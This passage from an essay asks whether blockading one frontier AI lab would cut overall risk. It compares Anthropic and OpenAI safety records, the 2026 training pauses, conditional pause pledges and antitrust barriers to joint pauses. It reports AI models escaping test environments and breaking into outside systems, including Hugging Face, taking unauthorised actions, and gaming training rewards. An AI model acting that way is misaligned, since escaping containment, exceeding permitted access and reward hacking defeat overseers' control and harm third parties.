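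Both companies then announced more access for outsiders. Anthropic said in October that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and OpenAI said in November that four outside organisations would work inside the company. Each company can still redact some of what the outsiders publish. The June criticism of Anthropic therefore looks out of date, and neither company seems clearly more open than the other.

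### The argument over Anthropic

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. The Index gives this some support, since Anthropic ranked first overall and led in five of the six areas.

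On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* called the company "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement, which accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first, and of using a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the center also says Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories include Nate Soares, Connor Leahy and the leaders of both PauseAI groups, but also people who want AI built as fast as possible.

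Anthropic did weaken its pledges, as the statement claims, but "quietly" is an odd word for it because the company published the new policy with an explanation. The charge about recursive self-improvement is harder to answer because Anthropic's own warnings support it.

None of this shows that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals, since a company can be unsafe and still be the safest in the race. The chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute both signed the statement four months after their institute ranked Anthropic first. The ranking and the signatures are consistent, because Anthropic's grade was only a C+. The transfer objection depends only on how Anthropic compares with its rivals, so someone could agree with the whole statement and still think that slowing Anthropic would increase the risk.

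The same distinction applies to a remark by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That could be true of the most careful company if it were also the most likely to build superintelligence first. Suppose Anthropic had a 70% chance of being first and a less careful rival had a 30% chance, and that the chance of catastrophe was 10% if Anthropic was first and 15% if the rival was. Anthropic would contribute 7 percentage points of risk and the rival 4.5.

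Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm its models do now. If she is right, the company's reputation for caution may depend on which dangers people consider.

Jacob Coxon's criticism bears more directly on the comparison, because he worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Fortune, 2026). He said that staff at OpenAI hadn't deeply absorbed what was at stake, whereas staff at Anthropic understood the risks well but were locked in a race. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he didn't call it fake.

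Coxon resigned two months before his equity in Anthropic would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong. If he is right, the two companies differ more in what their employees believe than in what the companies do. Those beliefs might still matter in an emergency, because employees who understood the danger could be quicker to insist on stopping.

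### Whether caution lasts

The Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to danger limits. Anthropic's reason was that rivals would carry on regardless, and this was not unusual. One reviewer said OpenAI's updated safety framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the Index's findings as a sign that voluntary safety measures were eroding before governments had replaced them.

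If a company loosens its standards whenever its rivals are lax, the difference in caution between them shrinks. Meta also loosened its standards while it was well behind, so leading the race can't be the whole explanation. Competition seems to affect companies wherever they are in the race, so a careful company that kept its lead might still have become less careful.

The rankings can also change quickly. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Anthropic came first both times, which is some evidence that its advantage lasts. But the company now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

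There is some evidence on the other side. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI, which had a lower grade, halted important training in the summer of 2026 while competing for first place, though only after the Hugging Face break-in. So leading companies will sometimes stop for safety, but none is yet known to have given up the lead by doing so.

### A smaller gap between A and B

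Nobody knows how to convert a C+ or a cheating rate into a chance of catastrophe, but it is easy to calculate how much the size of the gap matters. In the earlier example, company A's chance of catastrophe was 10% and company B's was 15%. Lowering A's chance of being first by five percentage points and raising B's by the same amount increased the total risk from 13% to 13.25%.

Suppose A's figure is 14% instead. With a 0.4 probability that A is first and 0.6 that B is, the total risk is 0.4 × 14% + 0.6 × 15%, or 14.6%. After the same blockade, it is 0.35 × 14% + 0.65 × 15%, or 14.65%. The blockade adds 0.05 percentage points, a fifth as much as before. Rules that cut every company's risk by about 0.34% of its current level would offset this increase, compared with 1.9% when the gap was wider.

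Uncertainty about which company is more careful has the same effect as a narrow gap between them. Suppose B's figure is 15%, and someone thinks there is a 60% chance that A's is 10% and a 40% chance that it is 20%. A's expected figure is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20%, or 14%, so the blockade again adds 0.05 points on average. The tests give conflicting results for OpenAI and Anthropic, so outsiders may be about this uncertain.

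The objection is therefore weak when OpenAI and Anthropic are the only two companies that matter. It is much stronger if even a little of the lost lead goes to a reckless company. Suppose A loses five percentage points of its chance of being first. B gains four of them, and the fifth goes to C, a company with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is first. B's gain adds 0.04 points to the total risk and C's adds 0.16, so C accounts for four-fifths of the added risk after gaining a fifth of what A lost.

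These figures are invented, but both the Index and Gray Swan's test put xAI and some Chinese developers far behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone choosing between a blockade of OpenAI and one of Anthropic should probably worry less about small differences between the two companies than about how likely either blockade is to help a company like xAI.

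## Whether restraint at one company spreads to others

Anyone who defends a blockade by appealing to norms predicts that a change at one company will affect what the others do. The best evidence for that prediction comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within two weeks of each other that they had paused some training. The disclosures came soon after more than 1,100 people at the leading companies signed a letter asking for a way to slow down.

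### Summer 2026, in order

By the end of July, more than 1,200 AI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter petitioning Washington. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and wanted "technical and governance tools" for pacing development across the whole frontier. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nearly half of the first day's signatories worked at Anthropic.

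Most of the dates below come from the companies' own posts, including Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The last date comes from Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

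| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Employees publish the letter with 1,134 signatures, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorse it within hours |
| By 30 July | Altman says the break-in forced OpenAI to pause training |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its own models |
| 4 August | The UK's AI Security Institute reports unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 |
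| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out critical hacking ability in Astra |
| 14 August | Anthropic says it need not pause if its safeguards are followed |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its two-week pause |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses that it paused some training for several weeks |
| 12 September | The four biggest AI companies endorse a slower pace within nine hours |

OpenAI had already stopped the training when it made its announcement, three weeks after the letter. Axios reported Altman's remark about the pause just two days after the letter came out. Altman also said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. The company's leaders were evidently worried already, so the letter probably didn't persuade them.

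Anthropic didn't say when its pause began, but it stopped its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for "several weeks" and had resumed most of this training by 31 August. If "several" means at least three, the pause began by 10 August, eight days before OpenAI's announcement. In that case, Anthropic can't have been copying the announcement, though it may have noticed Altman's remark in July. Some of its training would also have been on hold already on 14 August, when the company was arguing that its most capable models didn't need a pause.

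### Imitation or a common cause

Some insiders did credit the letter. Nolan quotes Roon, a commentator whom many people believe to be an OpenAI researcher, who responded to the two pauses with "Pacing the frontier success story?" Roon then hoped that companies would act next time before any "absurd loss of control events", which suggests Roon thought those events were much of the reason the companies paused.

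The companies' own explanations also suggest that the letter had little influence on their pauses. Anthropic presents its pause as a response to its own incidents and mentions the letter only when discussing coordination between companies. OpenAI announced its pause without mentioning the letter. Both companies had publicly endorsed the letter, so they had no obvious reason to hide its influence.

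The two companies' restraint could easily have a common cause, since both had seen their models break into other people's computers. A person familiar with the matter said that the Hugging Face break-in had started a broader shift in thinking across the AI companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

Anthropic had also interrupted its work before the summer. In February it threw away three days of training on one model after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Neither the letter nor OpenAI's pause can have caused any of this.

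OpenAI's own safety framework also committed it to pausing development once a model reached the "Critical" level of risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI did not raise the possibility of Astra reaching that level until August, so the rule does not explain why the pause began in July. It may help explain why the largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI may also have been under pressure from its researchers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more of them would have left without a pause.

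Meta had also reported models escaping their test environments, and its chief scientist had signed the letter. Yet when Nolan wrote about Anthropic's pause on 2 September, she described Anthropic as only the second leading company to reveal one. So an incident and a prominent signature were not enough to produce a publicly disclosed pause at Meta. Meta may have paused something without disclosing it, as Anthropic did for weeks.

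The letter might still make a later agreement between companies easier, even if it had stopped no training by September. John Schulman, a prominent AI researcher, wrote that he signed because it would help to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Each company could now see that senior people at its rivals were worried and that those people knew the worry was mutual.

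### What did pass from one company to another

The clearest case that summer of one company changing another's conduct came when OpenAI told its rivals about a danger they shared. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted it to search the records of its own tests, where it found its three break-ins. It then urged other companies to search their records too. It also learned from OpenAI's account that a model could escape a properly sealed test environment, and strengthened its own.

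Outside inspection also spread. In a September essay, Amodei called for frontier companies to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and laptops. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this within days. OpenAI had already let METR's investigators into its offices after the break-in, so Amodei's essay may have hastened its commitment more than it caused it. Admitting inspectors also costs a company much less than halting training.

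In June, after the government's order against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 in the hope of avoiding a similar order, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). This is the best evidence that action against a single company can change its rivals' behaviour. But the government could have issued the same order to OpenAI, and could offer to leave it alone if it complied. Protesters who block one company's entrance can't credibly threaten every company, and a company that fears being next can hire more guards or tell its staff to work from home.

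### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Google DeepMind's main contribution came a week before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, when Demis Hassabis called for a US-led body to test frontier models. Google disclosed no training pause in the weeks that followed and kept releasing its Flash models.

Meta's leaders took different positions. DesignRush reported that on the day the company's chief scientist signed the letter, Mark Zuckerberg published an article arguing that superintelligence should reach everyone. xAI did not announce a pause either, and none of its staff are among the letter's most prominent signatories.

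Chinese developers kept releasing models and gave no sign of slowing. Amodei acknowledged in his September plan that China's cooperation would be hard to get. DesignRush reported that OpenAI had cut the price of one GPT-5.6 model by 80% under pressure from Chinese rivals.

The joint endorsement of 12 September was wider than any before it. Berkowitz described it as a commitment to put safety ahead of growth, even if that required sacrifices. Huamani found that other technology leaders resented the suggestion that they couldn't keep their own systems safe. By the beginning of December, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer models. The endorsement may have delayed these releases, but nobody outside the companies could tell.

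### Promises to stop if others stop

Conditional commitments, like the one Trazzi wanted from Hassabis, would let restraint spread without requiring any company to go first and fall behind. AI companies have made several similar statements, but few are firm.

The most formal commitments that depend on competitors' behavior are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce in one year the AI progress that would take two at the 2018–2024 pace. If Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, it will delay its work until it meets a similar standard. If only one competitor has a better safeguard, and it costs no more to copy, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

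Favaro and Clark's June essay for Anthropic comes closer to promising a pause but does not promise one. They add that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Altman and Jakub Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development "when needed", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

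At Davos in January, a Bloomberg journalist asked DeepMind's Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause. He replied, "I think so," according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), but what he would advocate may differ from what Google would do. His July plan is more practical. Companies would share models with a new body up to 30 days before release, and they could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.

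| Statement | What would trigger it | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, when it leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's policy, when rivals are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's policy, when a rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is much better and costs no more to copy | Anthropic |
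| Anthropic's June essay | Others at or near the frontier verifiably slow down | A verification system that doesn't exist yet |
| Altman and Pachocki's proposal | A judgement that slowing is needed | A proposed international organisation |
| Hassabis at Davos | Every other big company is willing to pause | Nobody named |
| Hassabis's July plan | Tests reveal major risks | A proposed US-led standards body |

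No condition in Anthropic's policy takes effect simply because a rival stops, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies. A pause at OpenAI could still have an indirect effect if it lasted long enough to give Anthropic a clear lead, because Anthropic has promised to be more careful in that case. But a ten-day blockade of OpenAI wouldn't come close to providing "clear evidence" of such a lead, especially with Google still working.

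Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, thinks Anthropic is talking about "an option they don't actually plan to take", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*. There is also some reason to be suspicious of OpenAI. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused it of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. Such audits would help companies check each other's promises.

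Outsiders can cite even a vague promise when they press a company to stop. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, reminding them of past statements that their companies would stop if AI became too risky to control. He said the Senate would act if the companies didn't, according to Axios. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused parts of their training by then or soon afterwards, but none of the three companies stopped development.

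### The case for going first

After Anthropic's June essay, some people who wanted a pause argued that the company was underrating its influence. In their scenario, Anthropic stops improving its models for three months, puts all its effort into safety and lets outsiders verify this. It announces that someone might soon build an uncontrollable AI by accident, and asks its rivals to join the pause. They argued that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would then be under enormous pressure to join, because their leaders had spoken of stopping if others did, and that three months would be too short for xAI or the Chinese developers to catch up by much.

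There is a precedent for one company's restraint influencing people outside it. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. Anthropic's warning was more believable because the company had given up revenue.

Critics replied that Anthropic could make such a move only once, and that it was very unlikely to start a worldwide pause. If nobody followed, Anthropic would have lost its credibility and perhaps its lead. Others thought a pause would persuade rivals only if Anthropic published specific evidence that frightened their engineers too. OpenAI's disclosure in July suggests the second group was right about the evidence, since it led Anthropic to act even though OpenAI had asked for nothing.

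Whether restraint spreads can depend on small differences in what companies promise. Suppose each of five developers will stop once a certain number of the others have stopped. If those numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first company stops unprompted, the second follows, and soon all five have stopped. If the second company's number is 2 instead of 1, only the first company stops.

Hassabis's condition at Davos was that *all* the other companies pause, which means four companies in this example. If every rival has the same condition, a pause by Anthropic would not lead any of them to pause, and neither would a pause by three companies together. Anthropic would have to persuade at least one rival to accept a lower number. The two sides' real disagreement is over whether a three-month pause could do that.

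The summer pauses were a poor test of whether restraint spreads. OpenAI announced the length of its first, two-week pause only after it ended, and Anthropic revealed its own after most of the training had resumed, so rivals had little opportunity to join. OpenAI's second pause, in September, was public while it lasted, and no other company appears to have joined it, but OpenAI was dealing with an escape by its own model and hadn't asked anyone else to stop. OpenAI's two pauses in one summer and autumn also showed that a company can repeat short pauses, though each one probably makes the next less striking.

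### Why companies can't simply agree

If one company's example isn't enough, the companies could instead agree to stop together. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American competition law is an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, whatever the reasons for them, including agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A joint pause could look very much like such an agreement.

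A company that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement with anyone. The risk grows as the arrangement becomes more reliable. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a developer's model fails a safety test, the developer pauses and tells the others, who then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. If the companies sign a formal agreement to do this, the terms that make it effective, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the evidence a plaintiff would need. Felstead thinks separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though a failed test at one company would still limit another's output.

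Safety may not excuse an agreement between competitors under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat a risk of extinction differently, but a company would risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. The antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google has made that risk less hypothetical.

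Governments could remove much of the antitrust obstacle. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and could say when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of treating it as automatically illegal. New guidance would not bind state attorneys general or stop private suits. Felstead's cleaner solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of danger, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. He considers this the least likely option in the near term.

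For now, companies face the least legal risk when they only follow one another's example. But there is little evidence from the summer of 2026 that they do this when it means stopping work, which weakens the norms argument.

### Whether any of it followed from obstruction

No public evidence shows that a blockade or hunger strike has changed a frontier developer's policy or any law. OpenAI and Anthropic explained their pauses at length, and neither mentioned protesters. Students occupied OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026, after the company had begun its first pause. Police arrested Reichstadter and three others at Anthropic's doors in November, two months after Anthropic endorsed a slower pace.

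The result that most closely matches a protester's demand came at Google DeepMind, where Michaël Trazzi fasted in September 2025 for a conditional promise. Four months later at Davos, Hassabis gave a favourable answer to a journalist's question. But he said he was already "on record" about what he wanted and that scientific collaboration near the arrival of AGI had always been his dream, so he seems to have been repeating an old view.

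In April 2026, a month after protesters on Trazzi's march asked him for a statement on a conditional pause, Altman moved slightly closer to their position. He wrote that OpenAI might at times need to work with governments and other developers on safety problems before going further. There is no evidence that the march prompted this, and in any case the marchers hadn't blocked anything.

Obstruction could have real effects without leaving evidence of them. A company would have good reason to deny that it had given in to a blockade, and an employee who signed the letter may have been thinking of the protesters chained to the door. A defender of obstruction can fairly point this out, but still needs some reason to believe that such effects exist.

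The summer's events suggest why forcing one company to stop may have little effect on its rivals. OpenAI's disclosure affected Anthropic because it revealed a danger that Anthropic's models might share. A stoppage forced by protesters gives rivals no such information. It also wouldn't meet Anthropic's condition for joining a pause, which is that developers in several countries agree to stop on the same terms. If protesters blockaded OpenAI successfully for a month, Anthropic could keep training without breaking its promises.
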